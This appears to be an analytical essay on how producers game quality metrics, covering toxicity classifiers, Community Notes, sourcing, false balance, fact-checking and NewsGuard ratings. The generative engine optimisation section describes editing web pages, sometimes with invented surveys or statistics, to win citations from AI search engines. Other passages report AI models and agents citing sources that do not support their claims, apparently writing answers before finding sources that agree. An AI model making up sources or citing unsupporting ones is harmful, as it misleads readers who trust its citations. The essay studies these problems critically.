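People who know that a classifier is scoring their writing can change the words it flags. The crudest way is to misspell an insult, as in "id1ot". Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that small misspellings could sharply lower the toxicity score from Perspective. Later versions were harder to fool. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) cites tests in which Perspective did better than strong alternatives against text written to deceive it. Misspellings are a fairly easy problem anyway, because readers must still recognise the insult, and a classifier can learn to recognise it too.

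Coded words are harder to catch. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how, after Instagram banned 17 tags that people used to promote eating disorders, people began using variants of those tags. They used the variants more often than the originals, and for more harmful content. A classifier trained before the variants existed would not have learned to flag them.

Intolerant content can be polite, so producers don't need a trick to get it past a measure of civility. Patrícia Rossini's *Beyond Incivility* (2022), a study of comments on political news in Brazil, distinguishes incivility, which is mostly a matter of tone, from intolerance, which attacks people's rights or equal standing because of the group they belong to. Rossini found that uncivil comments often gave reasons and engaged with people who disagreed. Intolerant comments were more common in discussions about minorities and civil society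 where people already agreed. *Beyond Hate* (2026) uses similar definitions to label images that contain text. Its incivility label covers a rude or dismissive tone, and its intolerance label covers prejudice, segregation and stereotypes that disqualify a group. An image can have either label without the other.

A classifier trained mainly on tone is likely to confuse the two. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings. Of the comments that Perspective scored as toxic but people found harmless, 82% were merely profane, such as one about "damn cultural colloquialisms". Of the comments that people found toxic but Perspective did not, the largest group, 39%, attacked people for their identity, and another 9% were threats.

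News programmes, where hardly anyone swears, cause a similar problem. In *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021), Perspective's scores correlated with human ratings of incivility at only 0.29 for whole transcripts and 0.51 for shorter segments. Perspective missed snide remarks on the cable channel MSNBC and rated the public broadcaster PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC.

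Suppose two people comment on the *Eastport Courier*'s story about the school buses. A parent writes, "Damn it, the bus was late again, and page 4 of the contract says they owe us a refund." A second commenter first writes, "These damn foreigners should stay out of our council meetings," then revises it to rank higher: "With respect, I feel that recent arrivals would be happier leaving council meetings to established families." A classifier that penalizes swearing would now rank the second comment above the first, although the commenter has only made the wording more polite and still wants to shut out the same people.

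The revised comment is still uncivil by the working definition, which covers how commenters talk about third parties. Platforms replacing Perspective could ask a language model to score incivility and intolerance separately, as the prompt in *Beyond Hate* does, and reward only comments that score low on both.

There is also some evidence that profanity is less of a problem for readers than hatefulness. In a survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some participants a post that was hateful but not profane, and others a post that was profane but not hateful. Participants found the hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, and the profane post more entertaining.

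Some of the experiments described above have the same weakness. The browser extension study used a toxicity classifier to score what users wrote, and the chatbot study relied partly on Perspective. If users in the browser extension study had only stopped swearing, their scores could have improved much as they would have if they had stopped insulting one another.

### Rewards instead of penalties

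Removal and filtering penalize incivility, but researchers have seldom tested how people's writing changes when ranking rewards civility. Such a test would tell a randomly chosen group of writers that courteous comments will reach more readers, and then show those comments to more readers. After several months, raters who had no part in the ranking would judge what the group had written. Even *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), with 9,386 participants over six months, changed the order of what participants saw but not how many people saw their own posts.

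Experiments with other rewards suggest that people respond to them. *Good Question!* (2026) reviews several, including one in which Reddit users who received a Gold award posted more, and their new posts were more like the ones that had won the award. This tendency could help or hurt civility, because people who learn that a courteous comment earned them readers may copy its fairness to an opponent or only its opening "thank you".

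Everyday rewards on Reddit depend little on civility. In *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of 11 million posts, toxicity reduced a post's likelihood of positive feedback by only about 5%, while clearer writing raised the odds by about 40% per standard deviation. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) compared users who received Gold or many upvotes with similar users who did not. The rewarded users later had about 2% fewer posts removed per day. Since the rewards were not for civility, this may only mean that people who feel welcome in a community follow its rules a little more closely.

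The *New York Times* came closer to rewarding quality with its Picks, a badge that its moderators give to the most interesting or thoughtful comments. Wang and Diakopoulos, in *The Role of New York Times Picks in Comment Quality and Engagement*, studied 13 million comments and found that the median quality score rose slightly after a commenter's first Pick, from 0.353 to 0.363, but returned to its starting level by the sixth comment. The score is a model's estimate of how likely a comment is to become a Pick, based on features such as length and vocabulary, so it would also have risen if commenters had only learned what a Pick looks like.

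Two other experiments encouraged better discussion without rewarding individual comments. Motherboard's *Feed the Trolls Says New Research on Internet Comments* describes one in which a well-known political reporter joined the comments under a random selection of 70 political posts by a broadcaster. Incivility fell by 17%, perhaps because commenters felt that somebody was listening. *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) tested cues that presented curiosity as the norm on a research platform populated partly by bots. People who saw the cues asked more questions in their own posts and were less toxic, but their comments on other people's posts did not change. The extra questions may reflect real curiosity, but asking questions is also the easiest part of curiosity to imitate.

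The closest thing to a test of a ranking reward comes from X's Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch. Until February 2022, a note needed a large enough majority of helpful ratings. The platform then began to favour notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree, and it told contributors so in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. The new rule rewards agreement across political lines rather than courtesy, but contributors knew about it and could adapt.

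Contributors and notes became less divided into two camps, and this held among contributors active in both periods too. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%. Bertani and colleagues suggest a reason that fits the models of effort. New contributors must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, and voting down bad notes is an easier way to qualify because pointing to an obvious flaw takes less work than checking the sources of a good note.

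The change was not an experiment, and the number of contributors was growing at the same time, so the new rule may not have caused all of this. It is even less clear whether the notes got better. The algorithm's estimate of their helpfulness did not change significantly. Ten independent evaluators read 160 of the notes and gave the later ones a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but with so few notes the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155).

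## Sourcing and balance: form without substance

An attentive rater can tell whether a comment is rude by reading it, but cannot tell from a news story alone whether its sources say what the story claims. The sourcing a rater can see is mostly evidence of quality rather than quality itself. The same is partly true of balance, and an editor who sincerely tries to be balanced can still mislead readers.

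### What has to be true of a source

Suppose the *Courier* reports that the town will pay the bus company $2.4 million a year, "according to the contract", and links to a document. That sentence is well sourced only if five things are true.

| Step | How the *Courier* could fail | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| The story names a source | It says only that "documents show" the price | The text of the story |
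| The source exists | The link leads nowhere | Opening the link |
| The source supports the claim | The contract says $2.9 million | Reading the contract next to the sentence |
| The source is reliable | The document is an early draft | Knowing the contract's history |
| The author relied on the source | The reporter copied the price from a press release and added the link later | The reporter's notes or drafts |

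The platform's sourcing classifier checks only whether the story names a source. Software that opens links could also check whether a cited web page exists, but not whether a quoted spokesman does. A language model can judge whether a public document supports a sentence in the story. The document's reliability is harder to judge, because a publisher's overall rating is weak evidence of the quality of a single document. The finished text doesn't show whether the reporter relied on the source.

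A story can meet a later step without meeting the earlier ones. For example, a story based on a trustworthy but anonymous nurse meets the last step but not the first.

An author relies on sources only if they could have changed the story. This matters even when the other four conditions hold, because an author who looks for support only after writing can often find some, even for a false claim. Suppose inspectors write twenty reports on the bus company's brakes and find them sound in nineteen. A reporter who reads all twenty will probably write that the brakes are sound. Another who has already written that they are dangerous can search for the one report that supports this and link to it. That source is named and real, supports the sentence, and may come from a reliable inspector, but the second reporter would have written the same sentence whatever was in the other nineteen reports.

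### Dressing up a page for AI search

Researchers have measured what producers gain in AI search by adding signs of sourcing. Services such as ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews retrieve web pages, write an answer from them and cite some of them. Publishers want those citations, and trying to win them is called generative engine optimisation.

Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues introduced that name in *GEO* (2023). For each search question, they gave the top five Google results to GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model edit it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

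Their main measure, which Dekel and colleagues say has become common practice, is a page's share of the answer. Each sentence that cites the page counts for

(number of words) × e^(−position / N)

where N is the number of sentences in the answer, so later sentences count for less. If a sentence cites several pages, they split its words equally. The totals are then rescaled so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%. In a two-sentence answer with 20 words in each sentence, the first citing the *Courier* and the second a rival, the *Courier*'s sentence counts for e^0.5, or 1.65, times as much. Its share is therefore 62%.

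An unedited page had an average share of 19.3%. The table shows the share after each edit and when that edit would leave a reader better informed.

| Edit | Share of the answer | Is the reader better informed? |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | If the person said it and it adds something new |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | If the figures are true and relevant |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | The facts are the same but easier to follow |
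| Add citations | 24.6% | If the sources exist and support the claims |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | Seldom, except perhaps for specialists |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | Yes, if the simpler text keeps the qualifications |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | No, and readers may become too confident |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | No |
| Add keywords from the search | 17.7% | No |

The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the often-repeated claim that such edits raise visibility by "up to 40%". The gain applies to pages already given to the model, so it does not mean that 40% more people will find the page or click on it.

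Improving fluency did about as well as adding citations. Readability is part of what makes a page good, so better fluency improves the page whatever the producer's aim. Adding quotations, statistics or citations improves the page only if the added material is true.

In one example from *GEO*, a page says Swiss people each eat 11 to 12 kilos of chocolate a year. The edit attributes the figure to a survey by the "International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rises by 132%. Readers can look up the survey if it exists, but if the language model invented it, they are worse off than before because the claim now looks checked. In another example, the edit adds an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about robots and work, and visibility rises by 65.5%. Aggarwal and colleagues present these examples as gains made "without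 adding any substantial new information", which is close to a definition of gaming.

An accurate citation can also hide a false figure in an AI answer. If the answer repeats the 70% figure and cites the robots page, anyone who opens the page will find the figure there, even if the editing model made it up.

In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) reviews 45 studies and notes that the original experiment did not strictly require the added statistics and references to be true. He proposes that a legitimate edit should keep the facts and their qualifications intact, add only verifiable evidence, contain no hidden instructions to the model, and disclose any commercial purpose.

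Some later methods come closer to this. The prompts in *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) tell the editing model not to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) measures both how visible the page becomes and whether the citations in the resulting answers are correct. But a prompt doesn't verify that the model follows it, and a model that has to add expert quotations to a page without any may still make them up.

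### Whether the edits still pay

Later tests have mostly been less favourable. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested the edits on more than 1,900 queries in six domains and measured how early the answer cited the edited page. With GPT-4o-mini, only three of 54 combinations of edit and domain produced a significant gain. All three were in product recommendation, and none came from adding citations, quotations or statistics alone. On debate questions, adding statistics moved a page down by 0.8 places on average. Putting the unedited page first in the model's input moved it up by 1.5 places. The few gains from editing also shrank as more pages adopted the same edit, since one page can move up only if another moves down.

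Puerto and colleagues attribute the difference from the earlier results to the measure, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier. This is probably only part of the explanation, since Aggarwal and colleagues also scored position separately, and quotations raised that score from 19.3 to 27.3. The two experiments also used different models and questions.

*Think Before Writing* (2026) tested three newer engines on the original benchmark and found that simple text edits did not reliably help. On GPT-4o-mini, edited pages got between 10.9% and 12.2% of the answer, against 13.3% for unedited ones. A method that adjusted broader features of the page raised the share to 18.3% with no loss in its quality score, so optimisation can still work when it goes beyond isolated additions. For product listings, Martinez similarly reports that ten of the fifteen hand-written edits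 in *E-GEO* (2025) had no effect or did harm, while systematically optimised prompts did better.

All these tests start with pages that the model has already received. Martinez also describes SAGEO Arena, an experiment on 171,003 documents that includes the search step. Editing the body text reduced pages' presence in the top 20 search results by about 9% and their final citations by about 6%. An edit that helps a page once the model has received it can therefore also make the search step less likely to return that page.

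Signs of sourcing thus seem to be an unreliable way for producers to get their pages into AI answers. In an experiment by Wan and colleagues, summarised by Martinez, models given conflicting pages strongly favoured those that addressed the question directly, often over those with scientific references or a neutral tone. Producers have little reason to fake references for an engine that gives references little weight, but a platform that ranks by sourcing would create that reason.

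### How often citations support the claim

Many producers now write with language models, which can supply the citations along with the text. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations 14 models gave when answering 130 research questions. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. The share of citations that supported the claim ranged from 39% to 77%.

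Allowing models to do more research made their citations less likely to support their claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supporting citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over 92% of links worked and were relevant throughout, so a score based on working, relevant links would not have shown the decline. The support figures may be somewhat too low, because the software assigns a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

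Results vary greatly between tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It adds that such benchmarks usually check whether a source supports the claim, but not whether the cited URL exists.

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews differ even more. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked 98,020 claims from answers to trending searches and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The true figure could be as low as about 5.3%, because the researchers did not read social media and video pages, which may have supported some of the claims. They found support for about 95% of health claims. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues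 (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that only 56.7% of cited statements had support.

The two studies used different questions and different tests. Agnoli and colleagues used a benchmark of medical conversations, with longer and harder questions than most trending searches. They checked only the pages attached to each statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the answer cited. An answer that attaches the right source to the wrong sentence would therefore pass Xu's test and fail Agnoli's. A platform that scores citation support would have to choose between these tests, and its choice could decide whether most of its content looked well sourced.

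Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely unrelated to whether the claims had support, so a platform that rates only the sites would miss many unsupported claims.

Some evidence also suggests that models do not always rely on the sources they cite. Agnoli and colleagues graded the answers against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and how well its citations supported it. Answers without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. This may be because the model writes the answer first and then looks for pages that agree with it, as the second reporter did with the brakes, but the study could not test this.

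*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation next to a claim supported it in only 30–46% of cases. Many other claims rested on search results that the model had read but never cited. Claims that no retrieved page supported were less factual, so support was some indication of accuracy in that study. It compared individual claims, whereas Agnoli and colleagues compared whole answers, in which good and bad claims can cancel out.

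Writers who use chatbots pass these errors on. Wiki Education, an organisation that brings students and other new editors to Wikipedia, checked articles that an AI detector had flagged. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two-thirds of them failed verification. They cited real sources that seemed relevant, but those sources did not contain the information.

Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that staff now ask writers of flagged text to quote the paragraph that supports each claim. A writer who read the source can do this quickly, but one who pasted in a chatbot's citation has to read the source first, and so loses much of the time saved by padding. The writer could ask the chatbot to find the paragraph, but if it finds one, the source does support the claim.

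Readers don't reliably penalize bad citations, which gives producers less reason to choose them carefully. In *Search Arena* (2025), people who compared AI answers preferred those with more citations, and irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) replaced one link in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one and found no detectable loss of trust. But participants in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) trusted answers less when the citations were random, perhaps because random citations are easier to notice than a single bad link. They also trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, so padding may help less with readers than with a classifier that counts links.

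### Three kinds of balance

A platform that asks for balanced coverage could want equal space for each side, a fair statement of opposing views, or weight in proportion to the evidence for each view. Software can check for equal space by counting the words and quotations on each side. A rater has to know the debate to judge whether a view is stated fairly, and a good test is whether people who hold the view would accept the description as theirs. To judge whether the weight is proportionate, a rater needs evidence that may not appear in the article.

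A story can give opposing views equal space without representing them fairly, or the reverse. It may give opponents half its space but fill that half with their weakest arguments. Another story may explain a minority view in two sentences that its supporters would accept as accurate, then spend twenty on the evidence against it.

Climate reporting is the best-known example of giving views equal space when the evidence for them is unequal. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff analysed 340 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. Another 35% presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses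 climate science, had concluded by 1995 that the evidence pointed to a human influence. Boykoff and Boykoff argued that the journalists had misled readers by following a professional norm of balance.

Newspapers have since changed. *Balance as Bias, Resolute on the Retreat?* (McAllister and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,856 articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019 and found that about 90% represented the science accurately. A producer's idea of balance can evidently improve, though these studies cannot show what caused the change.

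Experiments can show what readers take from articles, which counting articles can't. In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Dixon and Clarke gave people articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read a version with arguments on both sides were less certain that vaccines didn't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts disagreed.

Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) shows that balanced comments can mislead readers even when they have the correct numbers. Participants saw how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. Those who also read a comment from one economist on each side were worse at distinguishing claims that most economists accepted from claims that divided the panel.

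### Half the space for 5% of the experts

Suppose 95 of 100 toxicologists say that exhaust from the town's old diesel buses harms children's lungs, and five doubt it. The *Courier* drafts a story that quotes four toxicologists, all of whom say the exhaust is harmful. The platform scores balance by comparing the space each side gets, so the draft scores badly. The editor agrees with the platform that a fair story should present both sides, so the editor replaces two of the toxicologists with doubters and gives each side 400 words.

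The doubters now get 80 words for each expert who shares their view, and the majority gets about four, a ratio of 19 to 1. If the editor had picked four toxicologists at random, all four would have held the majority view about the harm 81% of the time (0.95⁴). They would have split evenly 1.4% of the time (6 × 0.95² × 0.05²). Readers who treat the people quoted as typical of the field will conclude that it is evenly divided.

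If balance means proportion to the evidence, this change to the story is gaming by the causal definition, because the score rose while the quality fell. That is true even though nobody tried to deceive anyone. Every quotation may be genuine and every view fairly stated, and the editor believes the story has improved. If the platform instead wanted equal space for each view, the mistake was its choice of which quality to reward.

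Dividing the space 95 to 5 would not be a good rule either, because it would leave the doubters 40 words out of 800, which may be too few to explain their reasons. Counting experts is also only a rough way to weigh evidence, since all 95 might be relying on the same weak study while the other five have found its flaw. A better version would tell readers how many experts agree and why, and give the doubters enough room for their best argument.

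Imundo and Rapp tested part of this remedy in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2022). They found that falsely balanced articles about climate change lowered readers' estimates of scientific agreement, and that statements about the weight of evidence reduced the effect. Koehler's results suggest that stating how many experts agree may not be enough, so explaining why they agree may matter as much.

A platform could score proportion only on questions for which someone has assessed the evidence, and nobody has surveyed toxicologists about most local disputes. Many questions also combine facts with values. Experts can say whether the exhaust harms children, but not whether the town should buy new buses or keep the library open. Expert opinion does not settle how much space each side of that choice deserves, and roughly equal space may be a sensible default.

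### Whether balance belongs to the article or the outlet

Opinion pages have long balanced views across articles, running a column in favour of new buses on Monday and one against them on Tuesday. A platform that scores each article separately for balance would penalise both columns. It would also penalise an investigation that is mostly about what the bus company did wrong, even if it reports the company's reply fairly. Producers would then have a reason to quote a token opponent in everything they publish.

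Ofcom, the British broadcasting regulator, allows both approaches. Its Broadcasting Code lets a broadcaster achieve due impartiality on political controversies within one programme or across a series. Ofcom adds that "due" impartiality does not require giving each view equal time. The programmes in such a series must be linked, deal with the same or related issues, and aim at a similar audience, so a broadcaster cannot balance a popular evening programme with an unrelated one that few people watch.

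Feeds tend to break these links because they show readers single articles. Suppose the *Courier* publishes ten columns for the new buses and ten against, and the platform shows each column in favor to 9,000 people and each column against to 1,000. Then 90% of what people saw supported the buses. The platform's ranking caused this imbalance, so lowering the *Courier*'s score for it would be unfair. But an outlet can also create such an imbalance itself by promoting one set of columns and hiding the other.

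Whether we should judge balance in each article or across several depends on the kind of balance. Each article has to represent opposing views and the level of expert agreement on facts fairly, because its readers may never see a better article the next day. Space for competing values can be spread over several articles if the same readers are likely to see them. A columnist who wants new buses can therefore spend the whole column arguing for them, but cannot misstate how much toxicologists agree on whether the old ones do harm.

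## Responses that are neither improvement nor mimicry

Besides reporting more carefully or copying the look of careful reporting, producers who want a better score can make fewer checkable claims (avoidance) or show readers different stories from among those they have already written (selection). They can also put a different headline on the same story (packaging) or publish a disclosure or policy that a rater asks for (policy adoption). Real producers have done all four. Whether readers gained often depends on whether we judge a single article, a Facebook page or everything the producer publishes.

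### Politicians who said less

Pagella Politica, Italy's leading political fact-checker, normally checks statements that are prominent in the news. A politician may therefore make fewer false claims after a check because of the check itself or because the controversy that prompted it has ended. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, avoided this problem by randomly selecting which politicians Pagella Politica checked for ten weeks in 2021.

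The researchers followed 55 mid-ranking members of the Italian parliament. Each week they randomly drew one MP who had made a false statement the week before, and then drew one of that MP's false statements. Pagella Politica published a fact-check of it the following Monday and tagged the MP on Twitter. The researchers also advertised a video of each check in the two postal districts around parliament, so that the other MPs would know about it. The checks covered ten of the 55 MPs. The study ran for 16 weeks, including three before the first check and three after the last.

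Mattozzi and colleagues collected all of the 55 MPs' public statements carried by the main Italian news agencies, whereas a fact-checker's own archive would have shown only the statements it chose to test. A classifier picked out the verifiable statements, and Pagella Politica identified those that were false. The table gives the weekly averages for the ten MPs before the checks began, and the estimated effect of a check.

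| Statements per week | Average before | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.67 | −0.38 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 |
| All verifiable | 1.73 | −0.42 |
| All statements | 52.2 | −6.5 |

False statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect lasted up to eight weeks. The number of correct statements did not detectably change, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise or fall of half a statement a week. The total number of statements fell by an eighth of the average, or about a seventh of a standard deviation. This drop is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that the MPs spoke less is weaker than the evidence that they made fewer false statements.

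If a platform had scored these MPs by the share of their checkable claims that were true, the score would have risen from roughly 60% to nearly 80%, based on the averages, even though the MPs made no more true statements to the public than before. The score would also have excluded about 50 of each MP's 52 weekly statements, because nobody could check them.

Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that the MPs replaced false statements with silence or with statements too vague to verify. Their averages fit silence better. Total statements fell by 6.5 a week and verifiable ones by only 0.4, so unverifiable statements must have fallen by about six. The unverifiable share of all statements rose only slightly, from 96.7% to 97.1%. Some MPs may still have swapped false claims for vague ones.

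Part of the drop in false statements would have happened anyway, because the researchers drew each MP from those who had just said something false. MPs who were eligible for a check but not drawn also made fewer false statements afterwards, though their drop was less than half as large. When Mattozzi and colleagues compared the checked MPs only with others eligible in the same week, the estimated effect fell from 0.38 to 0.27 false statements. Only ten MPs were checked, but a pilot and an observational study brought the total to 20 politicians and showed the same pattern.

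The MPs might have been making honest mistakes and learning from the correction. Mattozzi and colleagues doubt this, partly because MPs with another negative check in the previous year responded at least as strongly as those without one. But only two of the ten had an earlier one, so this is weak evidence. The stronger evidence against learning is that correct statements did not increase. An MP who had learned to look things up could have kept citing figures, correctly, while one who mainly feared another public correction could just stop citing them.

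Saying less can still help the public, because anyone who would have believed the missing false statements is better off. The checks therefore brought improvement if the goal is fewer falsehoods, but there is no sign that they helped voters know more about public affairs. Vagueness is worse than silence because it can still mislead. A newspaper can correct an MP who falsely says "crime doubled last year", but an MP who says "people no longer feel safe" may leave the same impression, and nobody can correct it. Mattozzi and colleagues say that the net effect depends on whether vague statements persuade voters less than checkable ones do, which they did not test.

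A ranking might affect politicians less than a fact-check does, because a fact-check is a public rebuke and a ranking only lowers their place in a feed. But the effect could also be stronger, since a classifier could score every post, while Pagella Politica seldom checks the same mid-ranking politician twice. A platform that scored accuracy would therefore need to track how many checkable claims each producer makes and how many of them are true.

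### Newspapers that posted different stories

In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its feed to show people more quality news and fewer uninformative posts. German newspapers had good reason to adapt. *Wie Facebook den Regionaljournalismus verändert* ("How Facebook is changing regional journalism") describes Facebook as the most important source of traffic for online news sites, which had to follow its algorithm's rules to get the most from the platform.

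Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, counted the newspapers' posts about substantive political issues. They used the print editions as a comparison, since a busy month in politics would add political stories to both. After the changes, the papers posted about 30% more substantive political news on Facebook. Coverage grew evenly across the parties, except that the previously underrepresented Left Party gained more. The concentration of political viewpoints within each outlet fell by about half a standard deviation.

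Facebook had asked for better content, and its users were offered more of it. But a newspaper can post more political news without writing any more. Suppose the *Courier* prints 40 political stories a month and posts 10 of them on Facebook. After a change like Facebook's, it still prints 40 stories of the same quality but posts 13, so its Facebook page improves without any improvement in its journalism.

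A print subscriber who has read all 40 stories gains nothing from the extra posts. Someone who reads the *Courier* only on Facebook can now read three more stories about how the town spends its money. If those stories replaced three restaurant reviews, that reader has lost the reviews, which may or may not be a good exchange. Readers may also scroll past all three stories. The 30% is an increase in the political news that newspapers offered. The amount people read could have risen by less, or by more if the new algorithm also showed each political post to a larger audience.

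For a platform, this kind of selection should count as improvement, because the content it ranks got better and nobody faked anything. A charity that funds local reporting would have reason to disagree, because the town has no more reporting than before. Under the causal definition, the answer depends on whether Y is the quality of the Facebook page or of the newspaper.

Selection can also mislead a platform about a producer. The *Courier* could post only its best-sourced stories on Facebook and leave its rewritten press releases on its own website. Each post would deserve its high score, but the platform would be wrong to conclude that the *Courier* is a well-sourced newspaper. That mistake could matter if the platform used the outlet's Facebook record to decide how prominently to show its website elsewhere, such as in search results.

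Over time, selection might lead to better journalism. If political stories bring in more readers than restaurant reviews, an editor may assign another reporter to cover the council. A comparison with print would miss some of that gain, because the new reporter's stories would appear in print as well as on Facebook. The 30% figure therefore mostly measures changes in what newspapers posted, and it could understate the total effect on political coverage.

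### Headlines that moved back towards print

Newspapers often give a story different headlines in print and online. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the two versions of articles from eleven large American newspapers by comparing their first 300 characters. Shen gave each headline a slant score, based on whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress were more likely to use its phrases, and a sentiment score from a language model. On average, the online headlines were more slanted and more negative than the print ones.

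On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show people less political content. Average views of news posts were about 27% lower in the next three weeks than in the three weeks before. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) describes this drop as part of a longer decline. People who saw a post were about as likely as before to comment on it or share it, so readers' tastes probably had not changed.

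The headlines changed almost at once. Shen compared headlines from the three weeks before and after the announcement, treating stories with more slanted print headlines as more political. Before the announcement, the slant gap between the print and online versions was 0.71 units wider for each extra unit of slant in the print headline. Afterwards, it was 0.41 units wider. The estimated change in the gap for sentiment was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the number of posts per day did not noticeably change. The slant gap narrowed about a third less over four weeks than over three, and Shen's regressions do not show how long the narrowing lasted.

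Shen suggests that editors were making fewer changes to print headlines for Facebook, rather than becoming more moderate. Rewriting a headline takes effort, and editors had less to gain from it once Facebook was showing political posts to fewer people. Another of Shen's regressions fits this explanation. Before the announcement, an extra unit of slant in print was associated with 0.34 extra units online, and afterwards with 0.63. The online headlines were following the print ones more closely, including when the print headline was slanted.

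One of Shen's examples also raises doubts about the slant measure. The *New York Times* printed a story under the headline "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act", which scored zero, or neutral. The online headline said "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" instead and scored −7.17, well to the left. The score presumably comes from the law's full name, which Democrats probably use more often than Republicans do. Many readers would find "dismantling" the more loaded word. A headline whose score moves towards that of its print version has changed its vocabulary but has not necessarily become fairer.

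The articles under the headlines stayed the same, but a headline can affect more people than its article does. Shen cites research finding that people shared about 75% of Facebook posts with news links without clicking the links. Suppose 1,000 people see the *Courier*'s post about the bus contract and 100 open it. If the editor changes the headline from "What the council isn't telling you about the buses" to "School buses will cost $2.9 million a year", the other 900 learn the price. The new headline is an improvement for them if the price is correct. If it is wrong, the headline misinforms 900 people who would have learned nothing from the old one.

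Shen also estimates how much of the online slant the algorithm caused, using a model in which readers, Facebook and newspapers each respond to the others. In the model, Facebook's algorithm made slant nearly three times as rewarding as readers' own preferences would have, and removing that extra reward would eliminate about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about why readers engage and what editors want. The July 2022 change, which did not require Facebook to define a neutral headline or train a classifier to recognise one, is more direct evidence. It suggests that a platform can sometimes reduce gaming just by making it less rewarding.

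### News sites that published a policy

NewsGuard, an American company founded in 2018, employs journalists to rate news sites on nine criteria. If a site seems likely to fail one, NewsGuard tells the publisher what is missing and gives it a chance to respond. In *More Than 2,100 Websites Improve their Journalism Trust Practices* (2022), the company counted 2,141 of the 8,414 sites it had rated, or 25.4%, as having improved after such an exchange.

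Improvement here could range from retraining the newsroom to adding a line to the "About" page. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, updated in April 2026, lists the points for each criterion. A site gets either all of a criterion's points or none. The last column of the table shows what a failing site would normally have to do to pass.

| Criterion | Points | What it takes to pass |
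|---|---|---|
| Does not publish significant false or misleading content | 22 | Changed reporting |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 | Changed reporting |
| Corrects errors | 12.5 | Regular published corrections |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 | Often a label or a stated point of view |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 | Changed headlines |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 | A notice |
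| Labels advertising | 7.5 | Labels |
| Says who is in charge | 5 | A name and a way to make contact |
| Names its authors | 5 | Names, with contact details or biographies |

NewsGuard gives a site at most 37.5 points for notices and labels, and the other 62.5 depend on what the site publishes and how it corrects mistakes. It treats sites with 60 points or more as generally credible, so notices and labels alone cannot bring a site to that threshold. But they can change the rating of a site just below 60. For example, a site with 57.5 points that starts naming its authors rises to 62.5, and its rating goes from unreliable to credible without any change in its reporting.

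The corrections criterion is harder to meet through paperwork alone. A written corrections policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. NewsGuard looks for at least one published correction a year, and a site can fail if it corrects errors only when NewsGuard's review finds them. A publisher could still correct a few misspelt names to reach that number, but it can fail if it repeatedly leaves serious falsehoods uncorrected.

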